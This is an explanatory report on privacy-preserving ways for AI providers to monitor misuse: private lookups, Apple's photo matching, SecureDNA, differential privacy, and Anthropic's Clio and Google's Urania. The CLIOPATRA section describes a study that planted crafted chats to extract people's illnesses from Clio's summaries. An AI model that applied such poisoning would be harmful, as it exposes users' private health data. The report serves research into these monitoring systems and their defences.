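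Computing power is therefore no longer the main obstacle for a database of this size. Davidson and colleagues had already estimated that their scheme, which is nearly identical to SimplePIR, would cost about $1 per 100,000 queries on a million 1-kilobyte records.

Bandwidth is a bigger concern. Checking a password against 250 million breached ones with YPIR uses about 1.5 megabytes (Menon, 2024), while an ordinary prefix lookup used about 32 kilobytes in Li and colleagues' tests. The difference might not matter between two data centres, but it would for a phone that checked every link over a mobile connection.

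Henzinger and colleagues compared a certificate check that has full cryptographic privacy with Chrome's existing check, which is similar to the prefix method. Chrome's check hides each certificate among about 1,000 others and uses an average of 240 bytes per connection. The fully private check used 1.5 kilobytes per connection plus a 16-megabyte download every week, about 13 times as much communication overall.

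### Private lookups on phones

Apple already uses PIR in Live Caller ID Lookup, an optional iPhone feature that can check with a company's server whether an incoming number belongs to a known spammer. Apple's *Understanding how Live Caller ID Lookup preserves privacy* explains that PIR hides the number, a relay hides the phone's IP address, and anonymous tokens prove that the phone is entitled to use the service without identifying it. Apple has also published the encryption software, described in *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption*, and an example server.

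In iOS 26, Apple extended the approach to web addresses. Apple's *Filter and tunnel network traffic with NetworkExtension* explains how developers can build a filter for parents, schools or employers. The phone first checks each address against a compact summary of the blocklist. The summary never misses a listed address but sometimes flags an unlisted one, so after a hit the phone makes a PIR query to check whether the address is on the list. text/plain's *First Look* (2025) compares this two-step structure to Safe Browsing's. Unlike Safe Browsing's, Apple's second step doesn't reveal a hash prefix.

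Meta checks links in Messenger against a list with millions of entries. It considered newer forms of PIR, like the single-server schemes above, but didn't find them practical enough for searching the whole list at once at its scale. Instead, it divides the list into buckets, and the user's device has to request one.

A device checking example.com/a/b/index.html looks for four forms of the address, from example.com up to the full link. Meta groups addresses so that all four forms fall into the same bucket, and the device requests only that bucket. If each check revealed a 16-bit bucket number, Meta could receive up to 64 bits about one link and perhaps identify it. Safe Browsing has this problem when a device sends multiple prefixes.

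The device must then search the bucket without exposing the link or seeing the listed addresses. Meta uses an oblivious pseudorandom function, which lets one party compute a fingerprint of its data with another party's secret key, without either seeing what the other has. The device disguises each form of the address and sends it to Meta, which applies its key and returns the results. The device removes the disguise to get the address's keyed fingerprints, then compares them with those in the bucket. It can't compute fingerprints for other addresses without Meta's help, so the bucket doesn't reveal what else is on the list.

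To hide the bucket number as well, the device encrypts it for a program in a trusted execution environment, and a third-party relay removes the user's IP address. The program also hides which part of the memory it reads, because an administrator could otherwise work out the bucket from the pattern of reads. According to *Advanced Browsing Protection for Facebook Messenger* (2026), a conference summary from Real World Crypto, the server learns neither the link nor the outcome of the match.

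That assurance comes partly from mathematics and partly from sealed hardware. As of March 2026, Meta intended to release the materials outside researchers would need to check the program, but had not yet done so.

### Who gets the answer

All of these systems send the answer to the user's own device. This suits phishing and spam calls, where the user wants to be warned, but not misuse monitoring, where the people it is meant to detect don't want to be found.

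If an AI provider let users privately check whether code matched a list of known malware, a student who had copied the code from a forum might welcome a warning, but someone deliberately working on malware would have no reason to run the check. Even if the software ran it automatically, that person could ignore a match without the provider knowing, because PIR hides both the query and the result from the server.

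A company can sometimes enforce a lookup on an unwilling user. A child may not want Apple's web filter, but the phone's operating system sends the query and blocks the page anyway. This works because Apple controls the software that loads the page, though the system doesn't automatically check apps that use their own networking code. An AI provider has much less control over its business customers, who write their own programs to send prompts.

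The provider can avoid this difficulty by making the PIR query itself and acting on the answer. But PIR then hides the link only from the list's owner, and the user has no more privacy from the provider than before.

Letting users see the answer can also reveal what is on the list. Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), in *The Apple PSI System*, point out that a user who learned even the number of matches could add test items and watch whether the number changed. This gives an organisation that wants to keep its list secret a second reason to prefer a system in which the user learns nothing.

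Private set intersection (PSI) is a protocol that lets two parties learn which items their lists share and nothing about the rest. Its designers can choose which party receives the result. A common method uses mathematical operations that give the same result in either order. For example, two banks might each have a list of suspected fraudsters. They turn every name into a number, and each bank raises its numbers to a secret power. They then exchange the results, and each bank raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. If a shared name corresponds to 2 and the secret powers are 3 and 5, both banks end up with 2¹⁵, or 32,768, and recognise a match. Real protocols use arithmetic that prevents anyone from working backwards to the names.

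Simple hashes would not be enough, because either bank could hash every name in a phone book and compare the results with the other bank's hashes. Raising the values to secret powers prevents this.

Early private set intersection (PSI) protocols worked best on lists of similar size. A password service's list may be millions of times longer than its user's, and *Finding Balance in Unbalanced PSI* (2025) presents a protocol for such cases built from single-server private information retrieval (PIR).

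### Apple's photo-matching design

In August 2021 Apple published a plan to find known child sexual abuse images in photos people upload to iCloud. It dropped the plan after a public dispute, but the design is still one of the most detailed examples of a private check that gives its result to the company rather than the user.

The check used NeuralHash, a type of hash that stays the same when someone resizes or crops an image. It worked as follows:

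1. Child safety organisations supply hashes of known images. Apple keeps only those that come from at least two organisations in countries with different governments.
2. Apple scrambles the hashes with a secret number and sends the resulting table to every device as part of the operating system.
3. When a user uploads a photo, the device computes its hash and uses the table to create an encrypted "safety voucher". The device can't tell whether the photo matched.
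4. Apple's server can open the outer layer of a voucher only if the photo's hash is in the table.
5. The inner layer contains a small version of the photo. Apple can open it only when the account has more than a set number of matches, initially 30.
6. Apple's staff look at the small versions. If they confirm the match, they disable the account and report it to the US clearing house for such cases.

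#### How a voucher opens only on a match

Steps 3 and 4 rely on a calculation whose result Apple can reproduce only if the photo is on the list. In an example with ordinary numbers, Apple's secret is 7, which it also publishes in a disguised form. The photo's hash is 5, and the table entry for that hash is 7 × 5 = 35.

The device picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3. It computes *Q* = 2×5 + 3 = 13 from the photo's hash, and *S* = 2×35 + 3×7 = 91 from the table entry and Apple's published value. It locks the voucher with *S* and sends it with *Q*. Apple multiplies *Q* by its secret, 7, to get 91, which opens the voucher.

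If the photo isn't on the list, the device will find a different entry in that place in the table, such as 42. Then *S* is 2×42 + 3×7 = 105, while Apple still computes 91, so Apple can't open the voucher. With ordinary numbers, anyone could divide 35 by 5 to find Apple's secret. The real system uses points on an elliptic curve, and nobody knows a practical way to do the equivalent of that division with them.

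#### The threshold

*The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2021) explains that Apple needed a new variant of PSI, one that reveals the matches only when there are enough of them.

To do this, the device splits the key to the inner layers into shares and puts one share in each voucher. The method is similar to working out where a straight line crosses the edge of a page, which takes two points on the line. Knowing only one point gives you no information about the crossing. The shares are points on a more complicated curve, which takes 31 points to determine. Apple gets one point from each matching photo, so it learns nothing about the key until the 31st match, when it can recover the whole key.

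The threshold was meant to protect people from errors in NeuralHash. Apple (2021) tested NeuralHash and found three false positives among 100 million ordinary photographs and none among about 500,000 images of adult pornography. It then assumed a much worse error rate, one in a million, and set the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. Apple ran these tests itself, and they covered accidental matches, not images altered to cause a match.

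Even the number of matches could be revealing, so devices would also send fake vouchers that looked like matches but didn't count towards the threshold. Apple said its servers would "learn nothing" about a user's photos below the threshold, but the technical paper is slightly more precise. The server can't tell real matches from fakes, but it can tell both from the other vouchers, so it learns that all the other photos are not on the list.

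Apple's threshold is appealing for misuse monitoring because 31 matches may indicate misuse when a single match could be a student's homework. But the design depended on conditions that AI providers usually lack. The device checked the photo before Apple's server opened anything, whereas an AI provider needs the prompt in readable form to answer it. The protocol also assumes that the device runs Apple's software as intended. Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge that a device that breaks the protocol can always hide some of its data and cause the server to undercount. Most users would have found that difficult to do because Apple builds the phone and its operating system. But a customer who connects to a model through an API uses their own software and could leave out the check.

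### A hidden list of dangerous DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem closer to an AI provider's. They need to see each order in full to make it, and they want to know whether it contains part of a dangerous virus or toxin. Their customers regard the orders as trade secrets. The list of dangerous sequences is also sensitive, because it could guide someone who wanted to build a weapon.

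SecureDNA, a project that screens such orders, describes two weaknesses in the usual approach. Screening software looks for similarity to dangerous organisms and flags so many harmless orders that experts must examine them one by one, an expense that deters some companies. And if the list is public, adding a newly discovered threat announces it.

The MIT Media Lab launched the project in 2019. As *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains, the system breaks each order into fragments and compares them with a database of hazards while both are encrypted. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) presents the full design. The team includes Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir, who co-invented the widely used RSA encryption system.

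The design uses keyed fingerprints, as Meta's does, but divides the secret key among several servers. The manufacturer's software disguises each fragment and sends it to these servers, each of which applies its part of the key. The software combines the replies into a fingerprint, which the system compares with a database of hazards stored in the same form. No server can compute a fingerprint alone, so someone who stole the database couldn't simply test known sequences against it. Propson (2023), in *Efficient Distributed Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions from LWE*, proposes a version of the fingerprinting step based on learning with errors, the assumption behind SimplePIR.

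The manufacturer gets the answer and can refuse the order. This avoids the problem of unwilling users, because the customer doesn't run the check and can skip it only by finding another manufacturer. The software was still available for free in April 2026.

With SecureDNA, a DNA manufacturer can already check its customers' requests against a list it can't read, without showing those requests to the list's keepers. An AI provider would be in the manufacturer's position, but dangerous requests are harder to match than dangerous genes. To work, a dangerous gene has to contain certain sequences, or close equivalents that scientists can predict. A dangerous request doesn't need any particular wording, so someone can write it in another language or spread it across several messages.

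### From exact copies to similar ones

Some private systems can already match by similarity. Apple uses private nearest neighbour search in Enhanced Visual Search, which recognises landmarks in people's photos. The phone converts part of a photo into a list of numbers that describe its appearance, encrypts them, and sends them to a server. The server finds the closest entries in its database without decrypting the query. As with caller lookup, the result goes to the phone.

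*Half-Moon Cookie* (Zhang, Chakraborti and Reiter, 2026) combines similarity matching with a way to deal with people who don't want to be checked. The system is designed for malware in email attachments. The sender's computer and a server jointly compute a fingerprint of the attachment, using a method that gives similar files similar fingerprints. They then check whether the fingerprint is within a set distance of any entry on the blocklist. Neither step reveals the file to the server or the blocklist to the sender.

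If the file passes, the server records a token for it that reveals nothing about its contents. Before opening the attachment, the recipient's computer makes a second, much faster private check to confirm that the token exists and that the server hasn't withdrawn it. This check fails if the sender skipped the first one, because there is no token, or attached a different file, because the token doesn't match it. The recipient also learns if the file has been added to the blocklist since the first check.

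The difficult part is making sure the sender computes the fingerprint honestly. The standard solution is to have both computers run the whole calculation under encryption. For an average attachment of 194 kilobytes, this would have taken 231 times as long as Zhang and colleagues' method for the fingerprint step and used 43,505 times as much network traffic.

Apple, Meta, SecureDNA and Zhang's team all built their systems for something other than AI prompts. No well-known published system applies PIR, PSI or private similarity matching to prompts to detect misuse, although a lesser-known one may exist, and a company could be using one unannounced.

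No one has published measurements of how well similarity matching would work on prompts. Zhang and colleagues caution that any fingerprint based on similarity will miss some files it should block and block some it should allow. With prompts, the choice of distance measure would probably matter a great deal. A request to write a phishing email and a request to write a training exercise about phishing may differ by only a few words, while two requests for the same malware may have almost no words in common.

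## The case for watching totals instead of individuals

A safety team has many questions that aren't about any particular person. If requests for help making fake-kidnapping phone calls doubled in a month, an AI provider could tighten the relevant filter and warn banks without reading any transcripts. A regulator could use the same figure to decide whether the problem needed a new rule.

On this view, totals alone can show which dangerous uses are growing. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compares Anthropic's tool for this purpose to Google Trends, which shows how popular a search is but not who searched. The paper also argues that totals can reveal risks nobody expected, whereas tests before release cover only the dangers testers thought of. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system from Google and suggests that knowing a chatbot's main uses could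 help its provider detect safety policy violations.

Watching totals protects people's privacy only if the collector can compute a total without seeing each person's contribution, and if the total itself doesn't reveal anything about an individual.

### Adding up numbers nobody can read

Secure aggregation is a protocol that reveals the total of many users' values while hiding each user's value. Suppose a bank, a hospital and a law firm each keep their own AI records, and a regulator wants to know how many of them had a severe hacking alert this week. The bank and the law firm did, so each has a value of 1, and the hospital has a value of 0.

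1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 99. The bank and the hospital pick 62, the bank and the law firm 35, and the hospital and the law firm 81.
2. In each pair, one party adds the number to its answer and the other subtracts it. They count as if on a clock with 100 hours, so 100 becomes 0 and −1 becomes 99.
3. The bank sends 1 + 62 + 35 = 98. The hospital sends 0 − 62 + 81 = 19. The law firm sends 1 − 35 − 81 = −115, which becomes 85.
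4. The regulator adds 98, 19 and 85 to get 202, drops the hundreds and is left with 2.

The random numbers, called masks, cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. Nobody can work out the bank's original number from its 98 alone, since other masks would have turned a 0 into 98.

If the law firm's computer crashes before it sends its number, two of the masks never cancel. Practical protocols give the other participants shares of each party's secrets in advance, so that they can remove the missing party's masks.

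The masks can't protect a group this small from its own members. The hospital knows that its own answer was 0, so it can infer from a total of 2 that both of the others had an alert. A dishonest collector could also fill the group with invented participants, then subtract their answers from the total to get the one real member's answer. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) lists such "Sybil" attacks as a weakness of this family of protocols.

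#### Prio and false reports

Prio, a system from 2017, uses two or more servers instead of masks. Each participant splits its answer into random-looking parts and sends one part to each server. The bank might split its 1 into 37 and 64, which add up to 101, or 1 on the 100-hour clock. If the hospital sends 82 and 18 and the law firm sends 9 and 92, the first server's numbers add up to 28 on the clock and the second's to 74. The sum of these is 102, so the total is again 2. The participants don't have to coordinate with each other, but the servers must not collude, as in two-server private information retrieval (PIR).

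Hiding the answers makes it easy to cheat. If the hospital sent 82 and 68, its answer would be 50 and the total would be meaningless, but each server would see only a random number. Prio requires every participant to attach a proof that its answer is in the allowed range, and splits the proof between the servers too. For a yes-or-no question, the proof can show that the answer equals its own square, which in Prio's arithmetic is true only of 0 and 1. The servers exchange a few random-looking numbers and learn whether the answer passes, but not whether it is 0 or 1.

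The proof can't show that an allowed answer is true. A law firm that wanted to hide its alert could send 0 and pass. This is a bigger problem for misuse monitoring than for most statistics, because the people being counted may have a reason to lie. An AI provider could avoid this problem by counting misuse with its own software, but it would then see every value.

Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a service that combines cryptographic aggregation with sealed hardware to reduce the trust that users must place in any one party.

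### What one noisy count hides

An accurate total can expose someone even if nobody saw the individual answers. Suppose an employer learns each month how many of its staff have ever asked the company's AI model about whistleblower protection. The count is 119 in May and 120 in June. If the only change was that one new employee joined and started using the model, the employer now knows that the new employee asked about whistleblower protection.

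Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the count. The designer picks a number called ε (epsilon), which controls how quickly larger errors become less likely. With a common type of noise and an ε of 1, the published count is exactly right 46% of the time. It is one too high 17% of the time and two too high 6% of the time, and undercounts of the same size are equally likely.

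Suppose the employer sees 121 in June. If the new employee asked the question, the true count is 120, and the chance of seeing 121 is 17%. If not, the true count is 119, and the chance is 6%. The result is therefore 2.7 times as likely if the employee asked. This ratio never exceeds 2.7, or *e* to the power of ε, for any result. An employer that initially thought both possibilities equally likely can become at most 73% sure.

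Liu and colleagues give the general definition. For any two sets of records *x* and *x′* that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

where *M* is the program that produces the result and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. A lower ε gives more privacy. At 0.1, the employer could become only about 52% sure. At 10, it could become more than 99.99% sure.

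More privacy means more noise. With an ε of 0.1, the count is typically off by about 14, which hardly matters for a total of 10,000 but would swamp a total of 5. This is one reason rare misuse tends not to show up in totals.

The ε values of separate results about the same record add up, so designers usually limit the total with a privacy budget. Many systems define a record as a single conversation rather than a person. If a provider published a weekly count with an ε of 1 per conversation, someone with one conversation in every count would have a combined ε of 52 after a year, which guarantees almost no privacy.

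If each user adds noise before sending an answer, nobody else needs to see the true value, but the errors accumulate. With 10,000 users and an ε of 1, the total would typically be off by about 136, compared with 1.4 if a trusted collector added noise once at the end. Cheu and colleagues describe systems that combine the two approaches. Each user adds too little noise to protect a single answer, and secure aggregation hides the answers until they have been combined and the total noise is enough to protect them.

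### Answers that many people gave

A provider can list some categories in advance, such as phishing and malware, but a new kind of fraud won't be on the list. If the provider instead takes the categories from users' own words, a category's name can reveal a secret even without a count. For example, "Stealing from the till at Miller's Bakery" probably describes one person.

One remedy, called partition selection, is to publish a category only if its noisy count passes a threshold. The noise is necessary because, without it, a minimum of 50 would reveal whether the fiftieth person was in the category. Liu and colleagues use partition selection to decide which keywords their system may mention.

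Cryptography can enforce a minimum even if the collector wants to ignore it. The method resembles the threshold in Apple's photo-matching design, but the shares of the key come from different people's devices. Each device computes the key from its answer, so identical answers produce shares of the same key, and 50 of them, for example, could be enough to unlock that answer.

Prompts are rarely worded identically, so a provider would first need software that reduces each conversation to a short standard label. Fake participants are also a problem here, since they could push a rare answer over the minimum count.

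### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic's Clio deals with free text by having AI models read and group the conversations. The name is short for "Claude insights and observations", and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) gives the tool's new name, Anthropic Insights. It works in five stages:

1. **Extracting facets.** A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants done. Its instructions are to leave out names and other identifying details.
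2. **Clustering.** A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. **Dropping small clusters.** The system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
4. **Summarising.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each group, along with some from other groups for contrast. It writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
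5. **Auditing.** Another model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes those that score 1 or 2.

In an example from a public dataset, someone asked for a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. The first model reduced this to a request for a social media caption about digital marketing. The conversation ended up in a group called "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".

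Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. They tested it on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, and it assigned 94% to the right broad category. On a second set about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions.

Tamkin and colleagues rely on several imperfect layers of protection, hoping that one will catch what another misses. They don't offer a mathematical guarantee, which they consider difficult to apply to such detailed descriptions.

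#### What it found for Anthropic's safety team

Clio found a large group of conversations, from many accounts, that asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they belonged to one spam operation, and banned them. Clio also led staff to a network of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and to several accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

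These cases are weaker evidence for watching totals than they first appear. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it skips the minimum group size and the privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In all three cases, designated employees who are allowed to read flagged conversations reviewed Clio's findings. The spam operation was probably large enough to meet a minimum group size, but Anthropic could not have identified which accounts to ban from a total alone.

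Clio's work on the safety filters fits the argument better, because a developer can fix a filter without knowing whose conversations it misjudged. The team had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with how often the filters flagged that group. The filters had been wrongly flagging job applications, ordinary programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

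Clio is less reliable for measuring whether a problem is growing. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different groups, so a difference in group size may be due to chance. The model that writes the descriptions also tends to exaggerate harm, and might call ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and the open-ended groups to understand what each category contains.

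In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research teams design studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received only descriptions and counts for groups of similar conversations. Some of these groups involved misuse, and Anthropic says it routinely shares such aggregated findings with its safety team. It removed or edited less than 5% of the groups in each study, mostly to avoid publicising ways around its safeguards. This is closer to monitoring by totals alone, though Anthropic doesn't report what its safety team did with the findings.

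### Guarantees and what they cost

Clio's privacy depends on models following their instructions. Urania, the Google system, produces similar descriptions with a privacy guarantee that holds even if the models make mistakes.

Urania adds noise when it chooses the centre of each group, and again when it measures the group's size. It skips groups that seem too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Finally, a model writes the group's description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversation, so it can't repeat a user's name or exact words.

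Liu and colleagues tested Urania on public chatbot conversations and judged its results against the topics found by a simplified version of Clio. Each ε value below is the sum of the values for the separate steps.

| Total ε | Share of topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest. Even the strictest setting allows one conversation to make a result up to 148 times more likely. The researchers couldn't tell which topics had disappeared, so a safety team wouldn't know whether the missing topics were harmless.

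An AI judge preferred Urania's remaining descriptions to those of the simplified Clio in 62–70% of cases, although it gave both very low marks when it scored them separately. For misuse monitoring, though, a missing topic matters more than a clumsy description.

Larger datasets help, because the noise doesn't grow with the number of conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They kept the total ε to 0.04 or less, so one conversation could make any result at most about 4% more likely. They still obtained roughly 800 groups after removing those with fewer than 50 conversations. But the noise ruled out precise comparisons of how people worded their prompts. The study also dealt with ordinary uses such as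 logos and floor plans, so it doesn't show how well Urania would detect misuse.

Other researchers are working on the same problem. *SHIP* (2026) presents a newer system and compares methods that offer formal guarantees, including Urania.

#### Hiding the conversations from the operator too

Urania protects users' privacy from whoever reads its results, but the company running it still has all the conversations. Google's "provably private insights", announced in October 2025, also hides the conversations from the company. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains how it works in Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes speech.

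If a user has agreed to help improve the app, the phone encrypts some transcripts and uploads them. Only approved programs in sealed hardware can decrypt them. A small AI model sorts the transcripts into topics, such as reminders or business meetings, and another program adds noise to the count for each topic. Google receives only the noisy counts. Its developers can change the question at any time, because the noise would hide one person's answer even if they wrote a question to single that person out.

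As with Apple's Private Cloud Compute, outsiders can inspect the published code. The phone checks a public log before it uploads anything. The system doesn't yet hide indirect clues, such as the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes to process it.

Google's descriptions differ on how much protection a person gets. Lagzdin and Ramage give an ε of 1 per user, while Cheu and colleagues treat each upload as a separate record. The two descriptions are equivalent only if each user contributes one upload.

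The main drawback is the loss of detail. An AI provider using this system to monitor for misuse might see the count for "weapons" rise without learning what people were asking. Processing power is another limit. According to slides by Tandon (2026), who works at Google, the system runs on ordinary processors with a fairly small model and handles up to about 100,000 inputs in one batch.

### Trying to get private data back out

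In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) of Adobe tested what happens when a summary quotes the conversations it describes. Mehta created 3,000 artificial conversations and planted traceable strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of them. When a program summarised each group of conversations by quoting examples, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any.

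Requiring at least 25 conversations per group and deleting anything that looked like personal data reduced the leaks to zero, but also cut the number of published groups by 41%, from 54 to 32. The zero is less impressive because the deletion rules included patterns for the planted strings. Mehta acknowledges that such rules miss descriptions that identify someone without a name or number. The test also didn't cover Clio, which rewrites conversations instead of quoting them.

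#### CLIOPATRA

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio running on their own computers. They wrote 100 artificial medical chats, hid each one among 1,000 real chats from a public dataset, and tried to work out the patient's illness from Clio's group descriptions.

They assumed that the attacker:

- knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from social media or a friend
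- has a list of the illnesses the target might have
- knows how the system is set up
- can add chats to the data that the system analyses
- can read the resulting descriptions.

Against a version of Clio running on Qwen models, the attacker recovered the illness from up to 65% of the chats, and nearly all of its answers were correct. On Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's instructions, the attacker gave an answer for 17% of the targets, and every answer was correct. Guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone gave the right illness about 22% of the time, but a guesser can't tell which guesses are correct.

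The attack became harder as the number of other chats grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it produced an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues argue that this is still a serious breach, because the attacker can be certain about the few people the attack exposes.

Across the four model families in the experiment, the attacker extracted the illness from 163 descriptions. Clio's automated audit rejected none of them and gave more than half of them the top privacy score, on the grounds that they contained no names or addresses and that age and gender were common information.

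The team also tried the attack on Urania with ε values of 25 and 50, which are so high that the guarantee means very little. At 25, the noise still cut the share of correct answers to between 15% and 51%, depending on the model, because Urania sometimes outputs a random illness and the attacker can't tell a real leak from noise. At 50, between 58% and 100% of the attacker's answers were correct.

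The results support formal guarantees, and one of the three researchers, Kairouz, also worked on Urania and Google's provably private insights. But readers don't have to trust his judgement, because each answer was either right or wrong about the illness.

#### Anthropic's response

The team reported the weakness to Anthropic before publishing. Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice but acknowledged the general risk. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive details and tighter limits on who can use Clio.

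In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic explained why it doubts that attackers would plant chats in its studies. An attacker wouldn't know what question the researchers were asking, or when to add chats, because Anthropic doesn't reveal the dates a study covers until afterwards. The planted chats would also have to be picked at random from an enormous amount of traffic, form a large enough group, and get past both automated and human review. Anthropic considers this possible but calls the effort "far out of proportion to the reward".

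Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or their acquaintances, may know about a study in advance. They add that criminals already send Claude very large numbers of conversations. A version of their attack designed to look harmless to human reviewers still produced an answer for 25% of targets on Claude models.

Random sampling is probably Anthropic's best defence against an attack on a particular person. Suppose a study includes one conversation in every 400. An attacker can compensate by planting more chats, but the target's own chat still has only a 1 in 400 chance of being in the study. In the experiment, the target's chat was always included. Sampling offers less protection against an attacker who can try many targets and doesn't care whose secrets come out.

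#### The outside audit

Anthropic also paid for a test of the real data from its 2026 studies. It gave specialists at Imperial College London the group descriptions and $1,000 in Claude credits. In two weeks, the specialists couldn't identify any user or find a breach of the privacy standard Anthropic had written for the release.

They did link one group to a popular open-source software project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the project. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy breach, since many unrelated people use the software and the link didn't identify any of them.

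The audit doesn't contradict CLIOPATRA, because the specialists worked only from published results and didn't plant chats. Anthropic's employees had also checked every description before release. The standard excludes the company's internal use of the tool, so the audit didn't cover the safety runs that staff can trace to individual accounts.

Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially in future studies. That should make both kinds of leak less likely, but outside researchers will see fewer of the small groups where a new kind of misuse might first appear.

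## The case against scanning and whether outside checks answer it

Apple's photo-matching plan would have kept the company from seeing ordinary photos, and its critics mostly accepted the mathematics behind that protection. They objected to a phone searching its owner's pictures on someone else's behalf. In their view, searching everyone's private content is surveillance even if the search is fully automated and only matches leave the device.

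In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and 12 other computer security researchers argue at length against client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's own device before the device encrypts or sends it. Governments took an interest in the method because end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, prevents companies from searching messages on their servers. A program on the sender's phone can still search a message before it is encrypted.

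### A wiretap on every phone

Supporters say client-side scanning leaves encryption intact while helping the police find serious crime. Abelson and colleagues reply that encryption protects little if a program has already searched the message. They call the method "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed" and want the law to treat it as wiretapping.

In the United States, a wiretap requires a warrant, and the average wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020. The researchers see that expense as a protection, because it forces investigators to choose whom to watch. Putting a scanner on every phone makes it cheap enough to search everybody.

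Unlike antivirus programs, which search a device on its owner's behalf, a scanner that reports to a company or the police works against the owner. Abelson and colleagues consider scanning under a court order more consistent with human rights law, but they oppose putting a dormant scanner on every phone because a government or a hacker could switch it on.

### What might go on the list

According to Abelson and colleagues, only a policy decision keeps a scanner for illegal images from being used to find anything a government dislikes. Extending the scanner from photos to text would take a software update. The European Union's early discussions already covered terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse.

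In 2009 China required every new PC sold there to include a program called Green Dam. The authorities presented it as a pornography filter, but it also reported terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement. A bug let any website take control of a user's computer. Green Dam shows what a government can do with a scanner it controls, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen in countries where courts can overrule the government.

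People can't check the list of hashes themselves. When cloud companies scan stored photos on their servers, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children gives them the hashes in confidence, as Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) explains. The companies generally aren't allowed to store the original images, so they can't easily check what image a hash represents either.

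Teague and Cohney (2024), in *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications*, give an example from Australia. After the national broadcaster published allegations of war crimes by Australian forces, based on leaked text and images, police raided it to identify the source. If the police could have added the leaked images to a scanning list, they might have found the source's phone. A rule limiting the list to illegal material might not keep such images off, because possessing them could be illegal.

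Civil society groups had similar fears about Apple's plan. Scheffler and Mayer (2023) report that the groups were especially alarmed that scanning could spread to other content under pressure from foreign governments.

### False matches

Messaging services carry billions of messages a day. Suppose one message in 100,000 is criminal, and a scanner catches all of these but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. For every billion messages, it would produce 10,000 correct alerts and about a million false ones, so about 99 in every 100 alerts would concern innocent people.

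A scanner for text could easily be that inaccurate. Abelson and colleagues describe a list of about 5,000 words, including slang for drugs and guns, that the European police agency Europol used for keyword searches. Scanning everyone's phone for those words would flag hunters, gun collectors and crime writers. The scanner might make more errors in languages with fewer speakers, because its designers would have fewer innocent texts to test it on.

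Scanners that match known images are much more accurate, as Apple's own tests suggested, than scanners that judge meaning. The argument from accidental errors is therefore strongest against scanners that judge meaning, which include most AI misuse monitors.

But a match is only as reliable as the hash list. Teague and Cohney cite Irish police figures for 2020, in which more than 10% of the images received from the US center were not child abuse material. This shows that a trusted organisation's reports can be wrong, but it doesn't measure the hash list's error rate, because the figure covers only images sent to the police.

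Someone can also cause a false match on purpose. Within 48 hours after code for Apple's NeuralHash was published, anonymous programmers had made images with the same hashes as unrelated pictures. An attacker could send such an image to a journalist or political opponent so that the scanner reports the recipient.

### Holding back

A scanner could affect people it never flags. A gay teenager might not send a message if a parent could receive an alert about it, and a reporter's source might not keep a document. Abelson and colleagues predict a "significant chilling effect" on free speech and democracy but don't measure it.

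The size of the effect probably depends as much on what people believe about the scanner as on what it does. The argument that someone with no abuse images has nothing to fear from a list of abuse images reassures only people who trust the list, so keeping the list secret makes this problem worse too.

### Apple's safeguards and withdrawal

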